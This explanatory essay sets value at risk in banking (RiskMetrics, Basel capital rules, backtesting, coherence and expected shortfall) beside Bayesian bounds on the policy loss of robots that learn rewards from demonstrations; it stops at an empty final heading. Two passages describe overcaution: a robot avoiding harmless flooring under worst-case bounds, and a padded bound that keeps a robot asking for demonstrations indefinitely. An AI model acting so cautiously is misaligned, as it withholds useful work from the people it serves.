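# Value at risk in finance and its lessons for bounding the policy loss of AI systems

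## What policy loss is and how a percentile bounds it

Value at risk is a percentile of a distribution of losses. If a bank's one-day 95% value at risk is $1 million, the bank expects to lose no more than $1 million on 95 days out of 100. Banks adopted the measure in the 1990s to report and limit their trading risk. Regulators then used it to set the capital that banks must hold against trading losses, though they have since largely replaced it for that purpose. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the percentile to artificial intelligence. Their motivating example was a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching people do it. They argued that anyone about to deploy such a robot would want a high-confidence bound on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. If the bound was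 too high, the robot could ask for more demonstrations.

### Policy, reward and loss

Researchers usually describe such a robot's task as a Markov decision process. This consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its action in each state. A reward function gives every state a number for how good that state is for the person the system serves: high for clean plates in the cupboard, say, and low for a broken one. To score a policy π under a reward function R, one adds up the rewards along a run and averages over all the runs the policy might produce:

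V(π, R) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are the successive states, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The formula gives the policy's expected total reward, or expected return.

Policy loss is the distance between this score and the best score available:

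loss(π, R) = V(best, R) − V(π, R)

V(best, R) is the highest expected total reward that any policy achieves under R. Both terms use the same reward function, so the loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when no other policy would do better. Low reward alone does not imply a large loss. For example, a robot in a kitchen with no free cupboard space may collect little reward and still have zero loss, because no policy could have collected more.

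Brown and Niekum call policy loss the "expected value difference", and other researchers call it regret. Its units are arbitrary, so a raw figure is hard to interpret. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) therefore divide it by the loss of a policy that acts at random. A result of 0 then means the policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random.

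### Why the reward function stays unknown

A programmer who knew the true reward function could compute the policy loss directly. But hardly anyone can write a reward function for putting dishes away in a particular home, so the system has to infer one. It can infer the function from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning, or from preferences, where a person picks the better of two behaviours.

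Many reward functions fit the same evidence. A reward function that gives every state the same number makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with any demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) lists such degenerate solutions as the main obstacle to inference. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) identified which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. Demonstrations cannot separate two reward functions that lead an expert to behave identically, and preference data cannot separate two that produce identical preferences.

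Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ does not change policy loss. The added terms cancel along a run except for −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's score shifts by the same amount. According to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this is the only ambiguity left when the data are unlimited and the expert follows a standard model of noisy choice. Under those conditions, an observer would know the policy loss exactly, at least in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

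Real systems get only a few demonstrations, which leave them uncertain about things that matter. Trinh and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of white squares, which carry a small penalty for crossing, and red squares, which carry a large one. After two demonstrations, their robot still lacks strong evidence of how the two colours compare, so it cannot rule out that its chosen route is a bad one.

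### The posterior

Bayesian methods handle the uncertainty by giving each candidate reward function a probability. The probabilities after the evidence D has come in form the posterior:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any evidence. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would have behaved as the demonstrator did. Computing the likelihood requires a model of how people act, usually one in which they choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(c × Q). Q is the expected total reward from taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards, and c is how reliable the demonstrator is. At c = 0 the person acts at random, and as c grows their choices approach optimal.

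Suppose a robot has seen someone carry plates around a rug instead of across it. The detour is better by one unit under one candidate reward function, and the two routes are equally good under another. Both candidates start at a probability of 0.5. With c = 1, a person would take the detour 73% of the time under the first candidate and 50% under the second, so one detour raises the first candidate's probability to 0.59 and five raise it to 0.87. If we changed only the assumption about the demonstrator, to c = 5, the same five detours would raise it to 0.97.

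For realistic tasks, nobody can write the posterior as a formula, so a program draws a large number N of reward functions from it and gives each the weight 1/N (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*). The posterior can be based on demonstrations, on preferences, or on a rough reward function that a designer wrote by hand and that the system treats as evidence (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*).

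### Why the worst case is too loose

One can try to bound the loss without using probabilities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the feasible set as all reward functions compatible with the evidence. If the true reward function is in this set, the true loss cannot exceed the largest loss under any function in the set. This guarantee suits someone who has no distribution over reward functions, which is the reason they give for using it. They acknowledge that the maximum may be too large to be useful, in which case one must gather more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

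The maximum policy loss is infinite unless the scale of the reward is limited, because doubling every reward doubles the loss without changing which policy is best. Brown and Niekum limit the scale by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features of the state and requiring the absolute values of the weights to add up to one. The worst case is then finite, but it puts all the weight on the single feature that differs most between the policy and the demonstrations, even if it is implausible that the demonstrator cared only about that feature. In their driving simulation, this bound rated a policy that tried to hit other cars as safer than a careful one, because the careful policy differed more from the demonstration in its choice of lane. Acting on the worst case can also make a system too cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red flooring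 because it could be lava.

### Value at risk

Value at risk keeps the idea of a bad case and sets aside the least likely ones. For a random loss Z and a probability α, such as 95%, the definition is

VaR(α, Z) = inf{ z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α }

The value at risk at level α is the smallest number z such that the loss stays at or below z with probability at least α. The Basel Committee's *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book* (2011), a review by experts working for the body that sets international banking standards, gives this formula for the loss on a portfolio. Brown and Niekum use the same formula, with Z as the loss of a fixed policy under a reward function drawn from the posterior. Trinh and colleagues let a robot stop asking for demonstrations once P(loss ≤ ε | D) ≥ α, where ε is the largest loss the user will accept. This condition holds exactly when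 the value at risk is no greater than ε. Some of the AI papers, including those by Javed and colleagues and by Brown and colleagues, apply the percentile to a policy's return instead of its loss. Low returns are the bad ones, so these papers take the percentile from the lower end of the distribution.

Suppose a household robot has learned from a few demonstrations to clear the table and put the dishes away. Its designers draw 1,000 reward functions from the posterior and compute the loss of its policy under each. The loss is 5 under 970 of them and 100 under the other 30, perhaps because in those 30 the owner cares a great deal about the rug that the robot walks across. The 95% value at risk is 5, because the loss has a 97% probability of being 5 or less and no smaller number reaches 95%.

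If the 30 bad losses are instead 10,000 each, the average loss over all 1,000 reward functions rises from 7.85 to 304.85, but the 95% value at risk is still 5. The choice of percentile matters as much as the losses do. At 97% the value at risk is also 5, but at 98% it is 100 with the original losses and 10,000 with the larger ones.

### What is random

The meaning of a percentile depends on what varies between draws from the distribution. In the household example, the reward function varies. Each draw is a hypothesis about what the owner wants, while the robot's policy and the kitchen stay fixed. The owner's actual reward function is also fixed, so the 3% measures the designers' uncertainty about it.

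This calculation accounts for luck within a run only by averaging over it. Suppose that under one of the reward functions the best policy earns 20 in every run. The robot's policy also earns 20 in 99 runs out of 100, but in the remaining run it drops a stack of plates and earns −480. Its expected total reward is 15, so its policy loss is only 5, even though one run falls short by 500. Javed and colleagues call ignorance of the reward function epistemic uncertainty and chance in the course of events aleatoric uncertainty. A percentile can also describe aleatoric uncertainty. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) applies value at risk to the outcome of a run when the reward function is known. Bounds that evaluators compute from the observed results of recorded runs also concern chance in what the system does. Few methods cover both kinds of uncertainty. *Risk-Averse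 Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does so where the unknown is how the environment behaves, and notes that earlier work on such ignorance had only averaged over the chance within runs.

For a bank, the randomness comes from the market. The bank holds its positions fixed, and the distribution describes how price movements over the next day or ten days would change their value. At the end of that period, the bank knows what it lost. Losses should exceed a sound one-day 95% bound on about 50 out of 1,000 trading days, so anyone with the records can check the bound by counting those days.

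The household robot's designers never learn its true policy loss, because it depends on a reward function that nobody observes. The bound on a given policy holds or fails only once, so a failure rate is meaningful only across many robots or many tasks, or in a simulation where the researchers chose the true reward function. So although both fields use the same formula, the probability in finance is a forecast that events will soon confirm or refute, while for the robot it is a degree of belief.

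### The questions finance had to answer

Over the following decades, banks, regulators and academics studied five questions about value at risk. The first was how to test it. Supervisors count exceptions, the days on which the loss exceeds the bound, but a 99% bound should produce only two or three in a year of 250 trading days, and the Basel Committee's review found that tests based on so few cases have little power to detect a faulty model. The second was whether the figures for separate trading desks add up. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues, 2014) lists among the long-standing criticisms that the value at risk of a combination can exceed the sum of the values for its parts. The third was the tail, the losses beyond the percentile. The paper also lists the criticism that value at risk doesn't measure the size of these losses; the best-known remedy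 is expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% or other stated share of cases. The fourth was the model, because someone has to specify the distribution of losses before taking a percentile of it, and a correct calculation from a wrong distribution gives a wrong bound. The fifth was gaming. A bank whose capital requirement depends on value at risk has a reason to bias its model towards a low figure, and a risk manager judged by that figure alone can keep it low by accepting larger losses beyond the percentile.

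## 1994 to 2002: banks adopt value at risk and regulators count its failures

In October 1994 the American bank J.P. Morgan published the method its own staff used to measure trading risk, under the name RiskMetrics. *Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), an account by the model's developers, describes the release as a fifty-page technical document with a free data set for roughly twenty markets. Banks had few common standards for measuring risk at the time, and RiskMetrics became the benchmark.

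The data set gave the volatility of each market (the standard deviation of its returns) and the correlations between markets. A bank that assumes normally distributed returns needs little else. It combines these numbers with its own positions to get σ, the standard deviation of the whole portfolio's daily profit or loss, and multiplies by a constant:

99% value at risk = 2.33 × σ

If σ is $1 million, the one-day value at risk is $2.33 million at the 99% level and $1.64 million at the 95% level. The main alternative, historical simulation, does not use the normal distribution. The bank applies the price changes from each of the last few hundred days to its current portfolio and takes the percentile from the resulting list of gains and losses.

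The normal distribution understates large losses, and the error grows with the percentile. Danielsson, Hartmann and de Vries (1998), in *The Cost of Conservatism*, followed 500 random portfolios of seven US stocks over about 1,000 trading days. At the 95% level, the normal method produced 52 exceptions on average, close to the expected 50. At 99% it produced 16 instead of 10, and at 99.95%, 3.6 instead of 0.5. Historical simulation overstated the risk, with about 8 exceptions at 99%, but its estimate depends heavily on whether the data include a crash such as that of October 1987.

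### The capital rules of 1996

In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for the capital that banks must hold against trading losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in January 1996 the Committee agreed. Deutsche Bundesbank's *Banks' internal risk management models and their prudential recognition* (1998) explains why large banks wanted this. They already ran more precise models for their own use, because the standard formulas took little account of positions that offset one another. Internal models also usually lowered a bank's capital requirement, which supervisors saw as an incentive to build good ones.

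The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) lists the conditions. A bank had to compute its value at risk every day, at the 99% level, from at least one year of market data. The figure had to cover price movements over ten trading days, because losses can build up before a bank manages to sell. Banks could compute a one-day figure and multiply it by √10, or about 3.16. The capital requirement was then

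capital = the larger of (yesterday's value at risk) and (m × the average value at risk over the past 60 business days)

where m is a multiplier of at least 3. For a bank with a steady one-day value at risk of $1 million, the ten-day figure is $3.16 million and the requirement is about $9.5 million.

### Why multiply by three

Many banks objected to the multiplier, and some argued that their models were precise enough without one. The Committee answered that the multiplier was needed to turn a daily estimate into a cushion against losses that accumulate over a long bad period. It also listed weaknesses common to the models: large price movements are more frequent than the normal distribution implies, volatility can change abruptly, and end-of-day positions leave out trading during the day. GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* adds that banks' stress tests and comparisons with their actual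 trading results supported a multiplier of three.

None of this yields the number three in particular, and observers had taken it for a political compromise. In 1997 an article by Stahl in the trade magazine *Risk* offered a derivation, which Danielsson and colleagues report. It rests on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a finite variance:

P( |X − μ| ≥ kσ ) ≤ 1/k²

Here X is the profit or loss, μ is its average and k is any positive number. If the distribution is symmetric, half of this probability lies on the side of losses, so a loss of k standard deviations or more has a probability of at most 1/(2k²). Setting that to 1% gives k = √50, or 7.07. A bank that assumes a normal distribution uses 2.33 instead, and 7.07 divided by 2.33 is 3.03. Multiplying the normal-based figure by about three therefore covers the worst error a bank can make about the shape of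 a symmetric distribution, if its standard deviation is right.

The result depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) gives a worst-case 99% value at risk of 4.28 times the value under a normal distribution if nothing is assumed about shape, and 2.83 times if the distribution has a single peak. Both ratios assume that the standard deviation is correct. Stahl used Chebyshev's inequality separately for the case in which volatility rises without the bank noticing, but errors in shape and volatility multiply. If volatility doubles and the distribution also has the worst symmetric shape, the bank would need a factor of six.

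Danielsson and colleagues thought the factor too high. They argued that Chebyshev's inequality covers even the strangest distributions, whereas researchers know a good deal about how large market losses behave. They also worried that banks had little incentive to improve their models, because a bank with a poor model would face a factor of at most 4 and a bank with an excellent one would still face 3. They proposed a lower minimum and a wider range above it. The Deutsche Bundesbank wrote in October 1998 that recent swings in volatility had shown how important the factor was and had ended the debate about it. Those swings supported a large factor, but they had no bearing on the complaint about incentives.

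### The backtest

How far the multiplier rose above 3 depended on a test set out in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each evening the bank records its 99% value at risk for the next day. If its trading loss that day exceeds the figure, the bank counts an exception. Every quarter it totals the exceptions over the past 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average.

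A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and its multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank might show, for example, that an unusual burst of volatility caused the exceptions, but a programming error would count against it. Ten or more exceptions put the bank in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4 almost automatically and the bank must start improving its model immediately.

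The Committee chose the increases to roughly restore 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days correspond to 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, and 3 × 1.14 is about 3.4, so five exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.4. The test used one-day figures because a bank's positions change too much over ten days for a fair comparison. As a result, nobody tested the ten-day figure that set the capital.

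A year of data does not reliably distinguish accurate models from inaccurate ones. For each possible cut-off, the table shows how often an accurate model would reach it and how often each of two inaccurate models would stay below it.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance that a model with 99% coverage has this many or more | Chance that a model with 98% coverage has fewer | Chance that a model with 97% coverage has fewer |
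|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 4.1% | 61.6% | 23.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.4% | 86.9% | 52.4% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 93.4% | 66.3% |
| 10 | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% |

A supervisor who rejected every model with seven or more exceptions would reject only 1.4% of accurate models, but would accept 37.5% of models that cover 97% of days. Lowering the cut-off to five would catch most of the 97% models, but would also reject more than one in ten accurate models. The Committee used three zones because no single cut-off keeps both error rates low.

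Under a normal distribution, the 97th percentile lies at 1.88 standard deviations above the mean and the 99th at 2.33, so an accurate 99% value at risk is nearly 25% higher than one that covers only 97% of outcomes.

### Contaminated profits

Value at risk assumes fixed positions, but a bank's actual trading result also includes customer fees and gains and losses on trades made during the day. The Committee discussed the worry that these items "contaminate" the comparison with value at risk. Fees are steady and positive, so they can hide a loss that the model should have covered. Trading during the day makes results more volatile, which can cause exceptions that the model was not meant to predict. The Committee therefore urged banks to test the model against both the actual result and the hypothetical result of leaving the previous evening's positions unchanged.

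Fee income can make a faulty 99% model look accurate. Suppose the model's figure is 1.88 standard deviations, which covers only 97% of days, and the bank earns a constant fee income of half a standard deviation per day. The market loss then has to exceed 2.38 standard deviations before the bank records an exception. That happens on 0.9% of days, close to the 1% expected from an accurate model.

Few banks followed the Committee's advice. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010) read the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008 and found that fewer than 6% tested their models on clean data. Those that did averaged 6.12 exceptions, against 3.18 for the whole sample. The researchers estimated that supervisors using the three-zone test would reject 23.5% of models on clean data, but only 10.8% when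 the results included both fees and trading during the day. Banks that use clean data tend to be larger and are more often European, but the difference persisted after the researchers controlled for the banks' characteristics, market conditions and regulation.

Contamination can either lower or raise the number of exceptions. The Spanish bank La Caixa published counts for both clean and contaminated data. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean data and three on contaminated data. In 2008, when trading during the day was more volatile, it had five on clean data and nine on contaminated data.

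### Independent exceptions

The error rates in the table assume that an exception on one day doesn't make another more likely the next day. The timing also matters to the bank, which can rebuild its capital or reduce its positions between exceptions if five come in separate months, but has to absorb the losses together if all five come in one week.

Two statistical tests separate the number of exceptions from their timing. Kupiec's test, from 1995, looks only at the number. If N exceptions occur in T days and the model promises a rate p, the test compares how probable the record is under p with how probable it is under the observed rate N/T:

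LR = 2 × [ N ln( (N/T) / p ) + (T − N) ln( (1 − N/T) / (1 − p) ) ]

The statistic is zero when the observed exception rate equals the predicted rate and grows as the two diverge. For an accurate model, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time, so a statistician testing at the 5% level rejects the model when the statistic is above that value. For a 99% model over 250 days, six exceptions give 3.55 and seven give 5.50, so seven are enough to reject the model.

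In 1998 Christoffersen added a test of timing. It compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often one follows an ordinary day. In an adequate model the two rates are equal. Adding this statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test, which a model can fail if it has the wrong number of exceptions or if they cluster.

### What the banks' records showed

Banks kept their daily figures confidential, so outsiders could at first test value at risk only on invented portfolios. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2002) provided the first direct evidence. Berkowitz and O'Brien obtained the daily trading results and 99% value-at-risk figures of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. They divided each bank's numbers by the standard deviation of its results to conceal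 the bank's identity.

The six banks recorded 3, 6, 3, 0, 1 and 3 exceptions, a total of 16 in about 3,640 bank-days. Accurate models would have produced about 36. At four of the banks, the average value at risk ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the actual 99th percentile of losses.

The exceptions that did occur were large and clustered in time. At one bank, the average exception exceeded the value at risk by 5.84 standard deviations. Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed. One bank had three exceptions in 585 days, about half the expected number, and passed Kupiec's test. It failed the test of timing, with a p-value of 0.008, because two of the three fell on consecutive days.

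Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a simpler one, known as a GARCH model. It used only the bank's past profits and losses, not its positions, and raised its forecast of volatility after large swings. It generally gave lower value-at-risk figures than the banks' own models and had exceptions on about 1% of days on average. In the autumn of 1998, its figures were 80% to 250% higher than in the preceding three months at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own figures changed by between −20% and +30%. The banks' models adjusted slowly partly because a rule required them to use at least a year of data. Some of the simple model's exceptions also came in clusters, but it provided similar protection in the crisis with less capital over the whole period.

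The Canadian record was even more lopsided. In *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, Perignon, Deng and Wang (2008) examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. They found two exceptions, where a 99% value at risk should have produced 74, and estimated that the banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%. The banks would not supply their data, so the researchers used a computer program to extract the numbers from graphs in annual reports, but small errors in reading the graphs could hardly explain so large a gap. In an earlier study of the same banks, *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks?*, Wang and Deng (2006) calculated that the Bank of Montreal could have cut its value at risk by 80% and still had only ten exceptions in 1,268 days, fewer than the expected 13.

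The figures were high for several reasons. Berkowitz and O'Brien point to fee income, which the banks counted in their results but left out of their models. When they subtracted each bank's average profit from its results, the average exception rate rose to nearly 1%, though the rates of the three most cautious banks barely changed. Banks also added up the figures for their trading units as if all the units would have their worst day together. The penalties gave banks another reason to report high figures, because regulators could demand more capital after a fifth exception but did not question a bank that had none. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the banks with the least modelling experience were the most cautious, as one would expect if their managers did not trust the models.

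### Why too much caution is a failure

A bank could avoid exceptions altogether by reporting an enormous value at risk every day. It would hold ample capital, but nobody could use the figure to judge how much risk the bank was taking. Berkowitz and O'Brien point out that the US banks' padded figures were less useful as a measure of actual risk. Padding is also expensive. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, noted that it affects competitiveness and described it as an implicit penalty on firms with inaccurate systems.

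Although the US banks' VaR figures were too cautious on average, the banks suffered losses far beyond them in 1998 because their models did not respond to rising volatility. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern on a larger scale in the financial crisis a decade later. Banks' figures were highly cautious before the crisis, but exceptions during it were excessive and clustered. An accurate 99% model goes a whole year without an exception only 8.1% of the time, so several clean years in a row are evidence that the figure is too high, but they show little about how it will perform in a crisis.

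### Counting the failures of a bound on policy loss

Suppose the designers of the household robot want to test their bounds the way a supervisor tests a bank's. Their procedure turns a few demonstrations into a policy and a bound on its loss, and they use it in many homes with different owners. Each home is one case, and it counts as an exception if the true policy loss exceeds the bound.

If the bound fails in a share p of homes, the chance that n independent homes all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the designers need enough homes that a bound failing 1% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record:

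0.99ⁿ < 0.05, which first holds at n = 299

A single exception raises the requirement to 473 homes. For a 95% bound, where the claim is only that p is below 5%, 59 homes without an exception are enough. In the running example, the posterior gives a 3% probability to losses above the bound of 5. Even if the posterior is right, there is only a 17% chance of getting through 59 homes without an exception, so the designers would need more homes and a rule that tolerates a few exceptions.

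A case needs a true loss that somebody later learns. A bank collects 299 of these in about fourteen months of trading. The 1,000 reward functions that the designers drew from the posterior cannot serve as cases, because any error in the posterior affects all of them.

The robot's owner could score its work every evening, but the scores would be contaminated, much as trading profits are. The robot that drops a stack of plates in one run out of 100 would look faultless on most evenings. The designers would also have to know what the best policy would have achieved in that kitchen. In a simulation they can calculate all of this, and running 299 cases takes only computing time. The result holds for people who behave like the simulated owners.

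The homes must also be independent. If the designers overestimate how reliably people demonstrate what they want, the bounds will tend to be too low in every home at once, much as the banks' figures were in the autumn of 1998. Adding homes that share this error tells us little about how often the procedure fails under other conditions.

The designers could also avoid exceptions by always reporting a bound of 100, the largest loss in the example. A robot that asks for demonstrations until its bound drops below 10 would then never stop asking, even where its policy was already good enough. A check for too few exceptions, as well as too many, would catch this. In 299 homes with this posterior, about nine losses should exceed the proper bound of 5, so a record with none would be a reason to suspect that the reported bound was too high.

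## 1997 to 2013: why percentiles of separate risks do not add up

When a bank adds up the value-at-risk figures of its trading units, as the US banks in Berkowitz and O'Brien's study did, the total can be lower than the value at risk of the whole bank, even though the units' worst days rarely coincide. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath showed this in the magazine *Risk* in 1997 and at greater length in *Mathematical Finance* in 1999. They listed four properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. Value at risk lacks the one that requires the risk of a combined portfolio never to exceed the sum of the risks of its parts.

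### The four axioms

Artzner and his co-authors called a measure coherent if it has all four properties. Let L be the loss on a position over a fixed period and ρ(L) its measured risk. In the lecture notes *Risk Measures*, Haugh interprets ρ(L) as the capital a bank must add to make the position acceptable, and most of the properties follow naturally from that interpretation.

- Monotonicity: if L₁ ≤ L₂ in every possible outcome, then ρ(L₁) ≤ ρ(L₂). A position that never loses more than another does not need more capital.
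- Translation invariance: ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a for any fixed amount a. A certain extra loss of $1 million calls for exactly $1 million more capital.
- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λL) = λρ(L) for any λ > 0. Doubling a position doubles every loss on it, so the measured risk doubles too.
- Subadditivity: ρ(L₁ + L₂) ≤ ρ(L₁) + ρ(L₂). Combining two positions cannot create risk that neither had before, and it may remove some if their losses come at different times.

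Value at risk satisfies the first three but not subadditivity. If each branch of a bank holds capital for its own risk, only a subadditive measure lets a supervisor be sure that the bank as a whole has enough. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, compared using value at risk to reading the temperature off a barometer. They complained that practitioners had treated coherence as optional for four years, because no known coherent measure was as simple and widely applicable as value at risk. To their knowledge, no risk management textbook had mentioned the problem.

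Haugh notes that one of the axioms, positive homogeneity, does not penalise concentration. A holding 100 times as large may be more than 100 times as dangerous, for instance because the bank cannot sell it quickly. But a measure that rose faster than the holding would violate subadditivity, which limits the combined risk of n identical positions to n times the risk of one. Some researchers therefore replace both axioms with a weaker one, convexity, under which the risk of a mixture of two positions is at most the weighted average of their separate risks.

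### Two bonds

*On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) uses two risky bonds that never default together to show that the value at risk of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the separate figures. Suppose each bond has a face value of 100 and a 4% chance of default, and the holder loses the full 100 if it defaults. The 95% value at risk of each bond is 0, because there is a 96% chance of no loss. Someone who holds both bonds has an 8% chance of losing 100, so the 95% value at risk of the pair is 100, although the separate figures add up to 0.

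Whether subadditivity fails depends on the percentile. At 97%, each bond has a value at risk of 100 and so does the pair, which is less than the sum of 200. At 90%, the value at risk is 0 for each bond and for the pair. Subadditivity fails only when the probability beyond the percentile is at least 4% and less than 8%, because a default by one particular bond is then too unlikely to affect the value at risk, while a default by either bond is likely enough.

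A bank that ranked its investments by value at risk could therefore prefer to put all its money in one investment. Haugh compares two ways of investing in corporate bonds that cost 100, pay 105 after a year and default independently with a probability of 2%. An investor who buys 100 units of a single bond has a 95% value at risk of −500, which is a gain, because a 2% chance of default is too small to affect the 95th percentile. An investor who buys one unit each of 100 different bonds has a value at risk of 25, because the 95th percentile of the number of defaults is five. Value at risk makes the diversified portfolio look riskier, although the concentrated one has a 2% chance of losing everything.

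### Expected shortfall

Acerbi and Tasche traced the problem to the question that value at risk answers: what is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases? They proposed asking for the average loss in those cases instead. For a list of equally likely outcomes, one sorts the losses, takes the worst 5% and averages them. The general definition is

ES(α, L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u, L) du, with u running from α to 1

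Expected shortfall is the average of the values at risk at all levels beyond the chosen one. For one of the two bonds, the worst 5% of cases include the 4% in which it defaults and another 1% in which it does not, so its 95% expected shortfall is (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80. For the pair, there is a default in all of the worst 5% of cases, and the expected shortfall is 100, less than the two bonds' combined 160. In Haugh's example, the expected shortfall is 3,700 for the 100 units of one bond and about 68 for the diversified portfolio, so this measure, unlike value at risk, correctly ranks the diversified portfolio as less risky.

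The average has to cover exactly the worst 5% of cases. Averaging every loss that equals or exceeds the value at risk can include more than that. For a single bond, whose value at risk is 0, it includes every outcome and gives an average of only 4. For the pair it gives 100, so this method violates subadditivity, as the percentile does. The two calculations agree for continuous distributions, where no single loss has a positive probability.

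Expected shortfall is subadditive, which can be shown with 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a loss for desk A and a loss for desk B. The combined expected shortfall is the average combined loss over the 50 scenarios where that loss is largest. It equals desk A's average loss over those 50 scenarios plus desk B's average over the same 50. Desk A's average over any 50 scenarios cannot exceed its average over its own worst 50, which is its expected shortfall, and the same holds for desk B. The combined expected shortfall therefore cannot exceed the sum of the two desks' expected shortfalls. The argument does not work for a percentile, because a percentile is the loss at a single position in the sorted list rather than an average over scenarios.

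Expected shortfall satisfies the other three axioms because they hold for each of the percentiles it averages. It also changes gradually with the chosen level. The value at risk of one bond jumps from 0 to 100 as the level passes 96%, while its expected shortfall rises steadily from 80 at the 95% level to 100 at the 96% level. Acerbi and Tasche argued that a bank with a value-at-risk system could switch to expected shortfall with almost no extra computation, and bank regulators later chose it to replace value at risk.

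### The defence of value at risk

Value at risk is always subadditive when returns are normally distributed. The 99% value at risk is then the average loss plus 2.33 standard deviations. Averages add exactly, and the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. The same reasoning applies to the wider family of elliptical distributions, some of which have much larger extreme losses.

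Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2005), in *Subadditivity Re–Examined*, extended the defence to other fat-tailed returns. They measure how fat a tail is by its index κ. For large losses, the probability of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x to the power −κ, so a lower κ means a fatter tail. Most financial assets have an index between 3 and 5.

In the simplest case, the probability of a loss above x is exactly x to the power −κ, for x of at least 1. The loss that such a position exceeds with a small probability p is then p to the power −1/κ. Now combine two independent positions of this kind. A very large total almost always comes from one very large loss, and either position can supply it, so the probability of exceeding x is roughly twice as high. This gives

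(value at risk of the total) / (sum of the separate values at risk) ≈ 2^(1/κ − 1)

For κ = 3 the ratio is 0.63, so holding both positions reduces the measured risk by about 37%. At κ = 1 the ratio is 1 and diversification does not reduce the measured risk. At κ = 0.5 the ratio is 2, so holding both positions doubles it. Daníelsson and colleagues proved that value at risk is subadditive far enough in the tail whenever κ is above 1, even if the losses depend on each other, provided they do not become exactly proportional in the extremes.

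The theorem does not specify how far into the tail is far enough, so they ran simulations, drawing 1,000 pairs of returns with a correlation of 0.5, estimating the 99% values at risk from the sample, and repeating this 10,000 times. Subadditivity failed in 1.7% of the samples with κ = 3, in 8.7% with κ = 2 and in 43.1% with κ = 1. With a million pairs per sample, the failures disappeared for κ = 2 and above. They also found no failures in data simulated from a model fitted to the daily returns of Microsoft and Goldman Sachs. The failures in small samples are therefore estimation errors. The published version of the study, *Fat tails, VaR and subadditivity* (Danielsson, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2013), attributes them to the coarseness of historical data. With 1,000 observations, the 99% value at risk depends on roughly the tenth-largest loss.

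Expected shortfall cannot be used where κ is 1 or less, because the average loss is infinite. Embrechts and colleagues note that no useful coherent measure exists for such losses, which can occur in catastrophe insurance, and that value at risk may be the only option left. Pooling these losses actually increases the risk. Actuarial Review's *In Praise of Value at Risk* illustrates this with several wells, one of which contains poison. Someone who has to drink is safer choosing one well than mixing water from all of them.

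### Where the defence stops

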